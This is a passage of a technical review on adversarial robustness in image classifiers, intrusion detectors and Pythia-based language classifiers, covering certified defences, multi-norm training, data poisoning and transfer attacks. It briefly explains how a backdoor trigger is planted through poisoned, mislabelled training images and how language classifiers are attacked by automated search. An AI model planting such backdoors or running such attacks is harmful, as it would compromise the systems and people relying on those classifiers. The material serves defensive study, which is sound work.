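|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 40.7% | not reported |
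| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.3% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.2% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt improves substantially on LiResNet at the larger budget. At the smaller one, it is only half a point ahead of a BRONet that has less than a twentieth as many weights but was trained on generated images. Adding such images to LipNeXt's training might widen the lead.

These guarantees also depend on accurate arithmetic. Power iteration, a common way to estimate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a radius. Brau and colleagues describe a test in which a flawed program certified 98.42% of MNIST images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for most of those images. They raise a similar concern about LipNeXt, which trains with low-precision numbers.

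### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain a certificate without restricting the network. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classify each copy with the base network and output the most common answer. The guarantee applies to the new classifier defined by this procedure, not to the base network.

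Suppose that the winning class has a probability of at least p over all possible noise. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise, but the original and shifted noise still overlap. Whatever the base network is, the probability of the winning class stays at or above

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The class is certain to win as long as this stays above one half, which gives the certified ℓ2 radius

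R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16. A perturbation of length 0.5 could lower the winning class's probability from 99% to about 91%, but no further.

Depth does not appear in this formula because the proof does not depend on the base network's internal structure. A 200-layer network and a 20-layer network with the same σ and p get the same radius. Depth matters only indirectly, through how well the network recognises noisy images and how long each run takes. The main difficulty is that ordinary classifiers handle very noisy images badly, and at σ = 0.5 the noise is about 16 times as large as a perturbation of 8/255. Less noise makes classification easier but reduces the radius for the same p.

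Cohen and colleagues used randomized smoothing to certify 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Neither of the 2026 LipNeXt models with two billion weights can match that. The one trained for the smaller budget certifies 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, and certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. The other classifies 41.0% of clean images correctly, and its certified accuracy cannot be higher than that. A LipNeXt trained for a radius of 0.5 might do better. Its certificate would also be certain, whereas a smoothing certificate has a small probability of being wrong.

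*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) addresses the noise problem by removing the added noise from each copy with a 552-million-weight diffusion model, then classifying the result with BEiT, a transformer with 305 million weights and 88.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet. The two models together serve as the base network, so the same formula applies without any bound on either. At the time, this gave the best certified ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The proof relies on the added noise, whereas diffusion purification uses similar models but has only test results to support it.

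### The cost of sampling and the limits in ℓ∞

No one can compute p exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates a lower limit from samples. If 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least about 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The diffusion method used 100,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet, whereas a network with a known Lipschitz constant needs only one run per image. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the main weakness of randomized smoothing.

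The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if the network gives every copy the same label, the lower limit on p stays below 1. At 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is about 1.23 with 1,000 samples, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000. A radius of 2.5 would require about 24 million samples, all with the same label.

Gaussian noise gives a guarantee in ℓ2 (*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, 2022). This can be converted to an ℓ∞ guarantee, but the converted guarantee weakens as the number of input values d grows. Changing every value by ε gives an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to R/√d. For a radius of 1.16, that limit is 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.8/255 on ImageNet, where d is larger.

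To cover the standard ImageNet ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of about 6.1. With 10,000 samples, the certified radius is at most 3.2 even at σ = 1, and noise of that size already spans the full range of pixel values. Other noise distributions certify regions of other shapes, so this calculation does not rule out every ℓ∞ certificate from smoothing.

### Certified and measured accuracy at the same budget

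On MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, certified training is at least as good as adversarial training. The best network in Mao and colleagues' comparison has a certified accuracy of 93.9%, while the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues has an accuracy of 88.5% under AutoAttack.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is far below the accuracy that the best networks keep under attack. At 8/255 in ℓ∞, the better of Kaulen's two 7-layer networks has a certified accuracy of 35.5% and a clean accuracy of 57.2%. The current record holder reaches 75.3% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. In ℓ2, the largest LipNeXt trained on CIFAR-10 certifies 55.8% of images at 108/255 (about 0.42), so it can certify at most 55.8% at the larger standard budget of 0.5. The best adversarially trained model keeps 87.3% accuracy under attack at that budget.

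Loose bounds explain very little of the ℓ∞ gap. The verifier timed out on only 1.3% of images for the certified network, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.8%. Most of the gap comes from the network itself, which is small and less accurate so that its robustness can be proved. No comparable proof exists for the 94-layer record holder, and a better attack could still lower its score.

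## Protection against attacks not used in training

Ordinary adversarial training, like a certificate, covers one norm and one perturbation budget, but an attacker can use others. A ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 can keep 48% accuracy against them but only 8% against ℓ1 perturbations. Training on several norms at once closes most of this gap on CIFAR-10. Attackers can also rotate an image, change its colours or tamper with the training data, and robustness in one norm gives little protection against any of these.

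An attack can depart from the training conditions in five ways:

- It uses a new algorithm within the same budget. The training objective already covers every perturbation in that region, so a lower score means that the earlier test was too weak.
- It uses a larger budget, which adds perturbations that the network never met in training.
- It uses another norm, which allows perturbations of a different shape.
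- It makes a change that no norm describes well. Shifting a picture by one pixel can alter thousands of values a great deal, although a person hardly notices.
- It poisons the training data.

### Budgets above and below the training budget

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each of five ℓ∞ budgets and tested every network at all five. The table shows most of the results under AutoAttack.

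| Training budget | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 71.3% | 41.1% | 7.1% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 75.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 74.2% | 56.1% | 26.8% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 68.1% | 57.0% | 31.3% |
| All five, with the budget as an input | 93.9% | 73.9% | 54.7% | 25.3% |

Training with perturbations of up to 1/255 gives little protection against perturbations of 8/255. Training at 8/255 also protects against smaller perturbations, because the larger region contains them, but it lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. The pattern was the same in a larger network. A WRN-28-10 trained at 1/255 had 7.4% accuracy at 8/255, barely more than the ResNet-18.

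The last row is Hou and Liu's own design, the Threat Conditional Network, which takes the attack's budget as an extra input and uses it to rescale and shift its channels. Hou and Liu state that it matches or beats the best specialist at every budget, but their AutoAttack results contradict this. At 8/255, the network trails the specialist by 6 points with a ResNet-18 and by 13 with a WRN-28-10. It is ahead only under weaker attacks such as PGD-20.

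A defender also rarely knows the attack's budget. When Hou and Liu set the budget input to zero and attacked at 8/255, accuracy under PGD-20 was 11.7%. Keeping the input at 8/255 prevents this but lowers clean accuracy to 87.4%, so the 93.9% in the table applies only when the defender knows there is no attack.

Even the specialized models were weak, as the 31.3% is far below the 44.3% that PGD training reached on a network of the same depth in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs, so robust overfitting may explain part of the difference.

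### Why ℓ∞ training can miss ℓ1 changes

The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. The table gives the size of two perturbations in each norm.

| Perturbation | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values change by 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| Twelve values change from 0 to 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

The first perturbation just fits the ℓ∞ budget, but its ℓ1 norm is eight times the ℓ1 budget. The second just fits the ℓ1 budget, but its ℓ∞ norm is 32 times the ℓ∞ budget. Neither budget allows every perturbation the other does, so a network can be robust to perturbations within one budget but not the other.

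If a linear classifier's score has weights wᵢ, an attacker can shift the score by at most ε·Σ|wᵢ| in ℓ∞ and ε·max|wᵢ| in ℓ1. If one classifier has 3,072 weights of 1/3,072 and another has a single weight of 1, the ℓ∞ attacker can shift either score by 0.031. The ℓ1 attacker can shift the first score by only 0.004 but the second by 1, the full range of a pixel value. Training against the ℓ∞ attacker does not favour the first classifier over the second.

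In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021), a ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 48.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 59.8% under ℓ2 and 7.7% under ℓ1. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change less than an ℓ1 attacker can. Spread evenly, the ℓ2 budget changes each input value by about 2/255, well within the ℓ∞ limit used in training. The most it can change any single value is half that value's range.

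### Union accuracy

Union accuracy counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in every norm.

Suppose a test set has ten images. The ℓ∞ attack fools the network on images 1 to 3, the ℓ2 attack on images 4 to 6, and the ℓ1 attack on images 7 to 9. Accuracy is 70% under each attack, so the average is also 70%. But the network classifies only image 10 correctly under all three attacks, so its union accuracy is 10%.

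Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest per-norm score, and it equals that score when every image that fails in another norm also fails in the norm with the lowest score. This happened with Croce and Hein's ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18, whose lowest per-norm score and union accuracy were both 7.7%.

### Training on several norms

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proposed two ways to extend adversarial training to multiple norms. Both run a separate attack on each training image for each norm. The average method trains on all the resulting images, while the worst-case method trains only on the one with the highest loss. With three norms, either method takes about three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

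Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the norms inside a single attack, which they called multi steepest descent. At each step, it

1. computes the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation
2. makes one candidate step per norm: the sign of the gradient for ℓ∞, the gradient scaled to a fixed length for ℓ2, and a step along only its largest components for ℓ1
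3. projects each candidate back into the budget for its norm
4. keeps the candidate with the highest loss and starts the next step from there.

The attack can begin with an ℓ∞ step and continue with an ℓ1 step, whereas the worst-case method finishes a separate attack for each norm before comparing them. All three candidate steps use the same gradient, so training takes about twice as much computation as for a single norm.

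Croce and Hein used the geometry of the norms to reduce the computation needed for training. For an arbitrary classifier, robustness to ℓ1 perturbations of up to 12 and ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 guarantees robustness only to ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.22. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so it must also be correct everywhere between the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ regions. This raises the guaranteed ℓ2 radius to 0.61, above the 0.5 usually considered. Deep networks are only piecewise linear, but Croce and Hein conjectured that the result would hold approximately. Their method, E-AT, therefore alternates between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks and leaves out ℓ2.

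The table compares union accuracy on CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues trained each ResNet-18 from scratch, while Croce and Hein fine-tuned their ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 for three epochs with each method. The times come from Croce and Hein's experiment.

| Training method | Maini and colleagues | Croce and Hein | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 15.6% | 7.7% | 151 |
| Average | 40.6% | 40.6% | 479 |
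| Worst case | 34.9% | 42.2% | 466 |
| Multi steepest descent | 47.0% | 42.6% | 306 |
| One random norm per batch | not tested | 41.0% | 161 |
| E-AT | not tested | 42.2% | 160 |

Every method is far better than ℓ∞ training alone, but their ranking is less certain. Multi steepest descent leads the worst-case method by 12 points in the first experiment and by 0.4 in the second, where repeated runs varied by up to 0.8 points. The experiments used different starting points and attacks, and Maini and colleagues found the worst-case method hard to tune. E-AT seems to offer the best trade-off between robustness and computation, since it needs almost no more computation than training on one norm.

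Three epochs of E-AT raised ℓ1 accuracy from 7.7% to 48.7%, with a modest drop in ℓ∞ accuracy from 48.1% to 44.3%.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of depth. Croce and Hein also raised a WRN-70-16 above 51% union accuracy with three epochs of E-AT, compared with 42.2% for the ResNet-18, but the WRN-70-16 was wider as well as deeper and was much more robust in ℓ∞ to begin with.

### The trade-off between norms

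Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some problems no classifier can resist two kinds of attack at once. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1. The input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y most of the time, and d weak features, each a Gaussian variable with mean yη and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is a poor predictor of y, but with η = 2/√d, the sign of the weak features' sum gives the correct label 97.7% of the time.

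An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can move the mean of every weak feature from η to −η but cannot reverse the strong one. For d = 3,072, this changes each weak feature by only 0.07. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but this uses the whole budget, so the attacker cannot also change the weak ones.

An example of class +1 under the ℓ∞ attack has the same distribution as an example of class −1 under the ℓ1 attack. In both, the strong feature usually equals +1 and the weak features have a mean of −η. Any answer a classifier gives is therefore wrong for one of them, so its error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ perturbations combined with small rotations and shifts.

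Photographs have many more features, and some may resist both attacks, so the theorem does not show how severe the conflict is in practice. Tramèr and Boneh measured it with a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, at budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and about 7.8 in ℓ1. Networks trained against attacks in one norm reached an accuracy in that norm of 71.0% for ℓ∞ and 66.2% for ℓ1. Without any conflict, a single network could reach a union accuracy of 66.2%. The best one reached 61.1%, about 5 points lower. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, because the test used 1,000 images.

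These networks were large enough to fit the data, since they classified all their training images correctly under both attacks, but they lost accuracy on new images. More training data might therefore help more than extra layers would, but Tramèr and Boneh did not test either change.

Gradient masking made the problem worse on MNIST. The ℓ∞-trained network learned first-layer filters that output zero for any pixel value below about 0.3, the training budget. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an ℓ∞ attacker cannot activate these filters. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can raise a few pixels above the threshold, but the gradient is zero below it and so doesn't indicate that this would work. Networks trained on all three norms learned similar filters. They seemed robust to gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but accuracy under the worst-case method was only about 50% when gradient-free attacks were added.

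### How concentrated ℓ1 attacks need to be

The geometric argument suggests that ℓ∞-trained networks fail against ℓ1 attacks because the attacker makes large changes to a few values. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much such changes matter by capping the change to any single value while keeping the ℓ1 budget fixed.

Undefended networks were vulnerable even to spread-out changes. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success with a cap of 32/255 or lower. But against an ℓ∞-trained transformer on CIFAR-10, the ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested. The geometry predicts this, since ℓ∞ training had already covered many of the spread-out changes. However, a second attack, SLIDE, kept 97% of its success with a cap of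 64/255, so the result depends partly on the attack.

With no cap and an ℓ1 budget of 4, a third of the usual one, Auto-PGD fooled the ℓ∞-trained transformer on 28.5% of the images the model had classified correctly. The figures were 8.7% for an ℓ1-trained ResNet-18 and 12.1% for one trained with multi steepest descent. This ordering fits the other evidence, although the difference in architecture may explain some of the gap.

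Shirian and colleagues also found that their uncapped attacks were sometimes weaker than they could have been. On an undefended ImageNet transformer, Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search missed many adversarial examples. A single run of an ℓ1 attack can therefore overstate robustness considerably.

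### Pre-training, fine-tuning and network size

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers a much wider range of networks. It adapted 40 pre-trained models, with 5 to 90 million weights, to six small datasets using ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255. Two training losses and three ways of fine-tuning brought the total to 1,440 combinations. The tests used clean images, AutoAttack in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and common corruptions such as blur and snow.

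Accuracy depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. Averaged over all datasets and tests, the best model reached 66% accuracy when all its weights were trained for 50 epochs. The best result was about 41% with five epochs and 43% when only the last layer was trained. Adversarially pre-trained models did best under these two schemes, which require less computation, while models with ordinary supervised pre-training on large datasets did best with the full 50 epochs.

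Larger models also did better. With full fine-tuning, the top-ranked model with 5 to 10 million weights averaged 53%, compared with 55% for the top-ranked model with 25 to 30 million and 66% for the one with 80 to 90 million. Rankings under different perturbations agreed more closely among large models, with an average correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.61 among small ones. A good ℓ∞ score is therefore a better guide to how a model ranks in other norms when the model is large than when it is small.

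However, such a correlation does not guarantee high accuracy, because all the models in a group could have low accuracy against ℓ1 attacks and still rank in the same order. The size groups also contained different architectures, and the study did not vary depth separately.

### Changes that no norm describes

In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, the CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255 had a union accuracy of 8.7% when the attacker could also shift the image by up to three pixels and rotate it by up to 30 degrees. Training on both kinds of attack raised this to 65.7%.

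Union accuracy covers only attackers who use one method per image, and an attacker could do better by mixing two. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller ℓ∞ perturbation, within one overall budget, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations in the same way lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Besides attacks bounded by the usual norms, these included colour changes, small spatial distortions, elastic deformations and changes made through JPEG compression. For each attack, they divided a model's accuracy by the best accuracy that a model trained on that attack could reach. A model with 40% accuracy scores 80 if the model trained on that attack reaches 50%.

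The defences did reasonably well on average, but every model did worse than random guessing against the attack that was most effective on it. A milder set of attacks would give higher scores, but the result still shows that a model can do well on average and fail completely against a particular attack. Dai and colleagues also looked at network size, extra data and training time, and warned that trends seen with a single attack do not necessarily hold for several.

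*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench lose a mean of 23.5 points from the ℓ∞ score to the worst norm, less than the 40 points that Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 lost at stated budgets. The 23.5-point figure is unreliable because the paper also gives it as the gap between average and worst-case accuracy, which the detailed results put at 11.2 points, and as the ℓ1 loss of the leading model alone. The paper lists several budgets for each norm without stating which produced the drop, and it tests ℓ1 with only one attack. It also takes the lowest per-norm score as the worst case, although that score can be well above union accuracy.

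Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced perceptual adversarial training to cover many attacks not used in training with one threat model. It replaces the norm with LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network responds to two images, and trains on adversarial examples within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. A slightly recoloured or distorted image can be close to the original by this measure even if many pixel values change. But LPIPS only approximates human vision, and the training still doesn't include attacks that exceed the chosen distance.

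To test whether a defense protects against unforeseen attacks, some benchmarks hold attacks back from training. Kang and colleagues built an early one, which supplied the elastic and JPEG attacks in MultiRobustBench. Dai and colleagues distinguish defenders who know all, some or none of the test attacks. Knowing some is the most realistic case for images, because a future attacker can use both old and new methods. Even a high score measures robustness only to attacks that the benchmark's designers thought of.

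### Poisoned training data

Adversarial training can limit one kind of poisoning. Suppose that an attacker replaces a training image x with a slightly altered version x′, no more than ε away, and leaves its correct label y unchanged. Since x lies within ε of x′,

L(θ, x, y) ≤ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(θ, x′ + δ, y).

The right-hand side is the loss that adversarial training minimises. If training makes this loss small, the loss on the original image must also be small, so the poison has done little harm. This holds only if the poison stays within the norm and budget used in training and the training attack comes close to the true maximum loss.

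If the attacker changes the label instead, the same objective trains the network to give the wrong label to the poisoned image and to every image within ε of it.

Backdoors usually combine a wrong label with a visible trigger. An attacker might add a white square to the corner of some training pictures and label them all "truck", so that the trained network classifies any picture with the square as a truck. The square can change a pixel value by its full range, 32 times the usual ℓ∞ budget, so robustness around a clean picture does not extend to the same picture with the square. Adversarial training may make the backdoor harder to disturb, because it teaches the network to answer "truck" throughout the region around each poisoned image.

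These conclusions follow from the training objective, but no experiment cited here tests them. The multi-norm studies all used clean training data. Hassanin and colleagues did too, although they described their attacks as data poisoning. A defender who cannot trust the source of the images and labels needs separate checks on the data.

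## Transfer of defences and attacks between architectures

Researchers developed most of these defences on convolutional networks, and a defence that works on one architecture may fail on another. Adversarial training transfers well to vision transformers and language classifiers, making both more robust, although transformers needed different training settings. The advice to build deeper networks applies less widely, since small intrusion detectors became easier to attack as they gained layers. Attacks also transfer between architectures, and adversarial examples built on adversarially trained networks fool other networks especially often.

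### Unequal comparisons with vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and uses self-attention to combine information from all of them. Early studies found these networks much more robust than convolutional ones. Bai, Mei and colleagues objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) that the studies had compared unequal models. The studies typically compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights to a transformer with 86 million, and the two also differed in training data, training length and image augmentation.

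Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights. After 100 epochs of ordinary training on ImageNet, both had a clean accuracy of about 77%. At a budget of 0.001, a quarter of one colour level, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At the standard budget of 4/255, both fell to 0%.

Adversarial training at first failed on the transformer DeiT-S, which reached only about 4% accuracy under PGD-5. DeiT-S normally needs strong augmentation, such as blending two images or pasting part of one into another. Adding adversarial perturbations to this augmentation made the training images too hard to learn. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised accuracy to about 44%. Using ResNet-50's usual training recipe also prevented the collapse, but accuracy under PGD-100 was 8.4 points lower.

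ResNet-50 in turn benefited from one part of the transformer's design. Switching to the transformer's optimiser made its adversarial training collapse, and strong augmentation made it unstable. Replacing ReLU with GELU, the smooth activation function that transformers use, helped considerably:

| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 26.4% |
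| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 35.5% |

The two architectures are therefore about equally robust at this size when each is trained suitably. The nine-point gain from GELU may be specific to the one-step attack Bai and colleagues used in training, since an unmodified ResNet-50 reached 35.0% with full adversarial training in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

Augmentation also explained transformers' apparent advantage against patch attacks, which overwrite up to a tenth of the image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy under these attacks and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with two of DeiT-S's augmentation methods raised its accuracy to 52.4%.

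### Transformers with enough data

Wide residual networks still led on CIFAR-10, where transformers overfitted the small training set. At AAAI 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported closing the gap with 50 million generated images (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). Trained only on real images, their ViT-B/2 reached 56.9% accuracy under the PGD-40 attack. When 90% of the training images were generated, accuracy rose to 73.8% under the same attack and from 77.2% to 94.4% on clean images.

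The table compares networks trained with the same generated images, at 8/255.

| Network | Weights | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.8% | 72.2% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

After equally long training, ViT-B/2 leads WRN-70-16 by only 0.6 points, but it has a third as many weights and uses just over half the computation per image. Most of the 4.3-point difference between the first and last rows comes from a larger transformer and five times as much training.

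A fairer comparison for the transformer in the last row is Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16, which reached 73.7% after a similarly long training run. The transformer scored 1.3 points higher with fewer distinct training images, though slightly below the 75.3% that the WRN-94-16 reached with MeanSparse.

The optimiser does not explain the transformer's lead. With stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for wide residual networks, ViT-B/2 reached only 75.1% clean accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues used the Lion optimiser instead. Lion raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by only 0.1 points.

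### Rankings on ImageNet and small datasets

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) compared transformers with ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows features from transformers. Both became more robust when a few convolutions replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into patches. With this change, ConvNeXt was the most robust architecture under ℓ∞ attacks.

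ConvNeXt also came first in the fine-tuning tests of *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. Two versions of CoAtNet, which combines convolution and attention, came next. A convolutional network did best on every dataset, although ConvNeXt was the only large purely convolutional architecture tested, against three large transformers. Among models with 5 to 10 million weights, a hybrid came first. Convolutional and hybrid models did better with the TRADES loss than with plain adversarial training, but the choice made little difference to transformers.

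In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 ImageNet models at a budget of 2/255. Larger models were more robust in several families, but the gains were small under this training method. Under PGD-20 at the same budget, accuracy rose from 31.5% for ResNet-50 to 33.0% for ResNet-152, and from 33.3% for DenseNet-121 to 35.3% for DenseNet-201. ViT-Large, with almost 14 times as many weights as ViT-Small, gained only 0.6 points. Huang, Wang and colleagues' rule for narrowing the last stage also gained less than a point on VGG and DenseNet.

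### Small intrusion detectors

An intrusion detector classifies network traffic as benign or malicious. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) trained fully connected detectors with one to five hidden layers on 78 traffic features. The listed layer widths imply about 5,000 weights for the smallest network and 153,000 for the largest. Without an attack, every network detected at least 99.9% of the malicious traffic.

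They then attacked the detectors with FGSM and repeated the experiment with MNIST classifiers that had the same hidden layers. For the detectors, ε is measured in units of each feature's standard deviation.

| Hidden layers | Malicious traffic detected, ε = 0.06 | Malicious traffic detected, ε = 0.1 | MNIST accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 70.0% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 53.3% | 42.5% |
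| 3 | 95.6% | 28.5% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 32.5% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 0.0% | 45.1% |

The deepest detector missed all malicious traffic at ε = 0.1. For MNIST, elShehaby and Matrawy describe the effect of depth as modest, but accuracy at the same ε was 15 points higher with four hidden layers than with one. They report no significance tests, and the MNIST networks were 87 to 91% accurate on clean images, which is unusually low.

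One proposed explanation is that an image has so many inputs that even a shallow network is easy to attack, whereas a shallow detector with 78 inputs gives the attacker few values to change. This fits the arithmetic for linear classifiers, but it does not explain why extra layers made the detectors so much weaker.

Size alone does not explain the drop in detection either. Adding a fourth hidden layer multiplied the number of weights by almost five, yet detection at ε = 0.1 improved slightly. Adding a fifth increased the number of weights by only 6%, and detection fell from 32.5% to zero. The comparison uses only one network per depth, so differences between training runs could account for some of these changes.

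The same researchers tested about 2,200 configurations in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, using FGSM, PGD and another iterative attack. The average attack success rate again rose with depth. They concluded that an undefended shallow network can be more robust than a deep, adversarially trained one. At ε = 0.5, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against a network with one hidden layer and more than half the time against two deep, adversarially trained networks.

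However, the shallow network used 30 features and the deep ones used 123, so the comparison mixes the effects of depth and input size. ReLU networks also seemed more robust than those with smooth activation functions, which elShehaby and Matrawy attribute to gradient masking. All their attacks used gradients, so a gradient-free attack might remove part of the shallow ReLU network's advantage.

These experiments provide very little evidence about very deep networks. The largest detector has five hidden layers and no shortcut connections, while the 94-layer CIFAR-10 record holder has more than 2,000 times as many weights.

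### Language classifiers of different sizes

Experiments on text cover a much wider range of model sizes. Howe and colleagues adversarially trained eight classifiers with between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion weights, based on the Pythia family of language models, and published the results of every run. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses these results to estimate how the computation needed for defence grows with model size.

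The attack was an automated search for text that the classifier would misclassify. In each training round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples and then trained the classifier on a mix of 1,000 clean and attacked examples. Canale added up the computation, including the search for attacks, needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10% or less on test examples while keeping accuracy on unaltered text within two points of its starting value.

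On the main task, recognising spam, the computation B needed to defend a model with N weights followed

B ∝ N^0.60,

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much computation to defend. Every Pythia model had read the same amount of text before the experiment, so the computation for this pre-training grew in direct proportion to N. As a share of pre-training, the computation for defence fell as N^(−0.40), from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

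Canale calls this result "scaling helps", a label for exponents below 1. It means defence takes a smaller share of a larger model's budget, although the total still rises. Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach the target, but each example took more computation.

The exponent was 0.35 for classifying film reviews, 0.40 for a password-matching task and 0.49 for a task about word length. Canale's rule, fixed before the analysis, counted a result as "scaling helps" only if the whole interval, widened to allow for several tests, lay below 0.9. The interval for the word-length task reached 0.93, so that result is undetermined.

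The training procedure also changed with model size. To keep total computation similar, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and strengthened the attack more slowly for small models. This probably inflated the small models' compute figures and made the exponent too low. Among the four smallest models, which were all trained the same way, the estimated exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

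As with images, the result depended heavily on the strength of the training attack. When Howe and colleagues trained against a weaker attack, no model of any size met the target against the stronger one. The exponent also applies only if the attacker's effort stays fixed. Canale notes that Howe and colleagues found that attacks gain more from extra computation than adversarial training does, so larger models may still become less robust if attackers also use more computation.

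### How shortcuts help attacks transfer

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial example on a source model and uses it against a different target model. The attack works when both models respond to the same change. Su and colleagues found across 306 pairs of models that transfer is most likely between closely related models, but attacks can also transfer between families. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision Transformers* that adversarial patches developed for convolutional networks also fooled transformers, and that a transformer's resistance depended strongly on its pre-training.

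Shortcuts make a source model more useful to an attacker. A residual block outputs z + f(z), so its derivative is 1 + f′. In a network with three blocks, the gradient contains the product

(1 + f₁′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₃′).

In a network with three residual blocks, the gradient contains a product of three factors of the form 1 + f′, where the 1 comes from the shortcut and f′ from the branch. Expanding the product gives eight terms, one for each route through the network. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, changed each factor to 1 + γf′, with γ below 1. With γ = 0.5, the route through all three branches keeps an eighth of its weight, while the route along the shortcuts keeps all of it. Wu and colleagues believe the shortcuts carry simple image features that many networks share.

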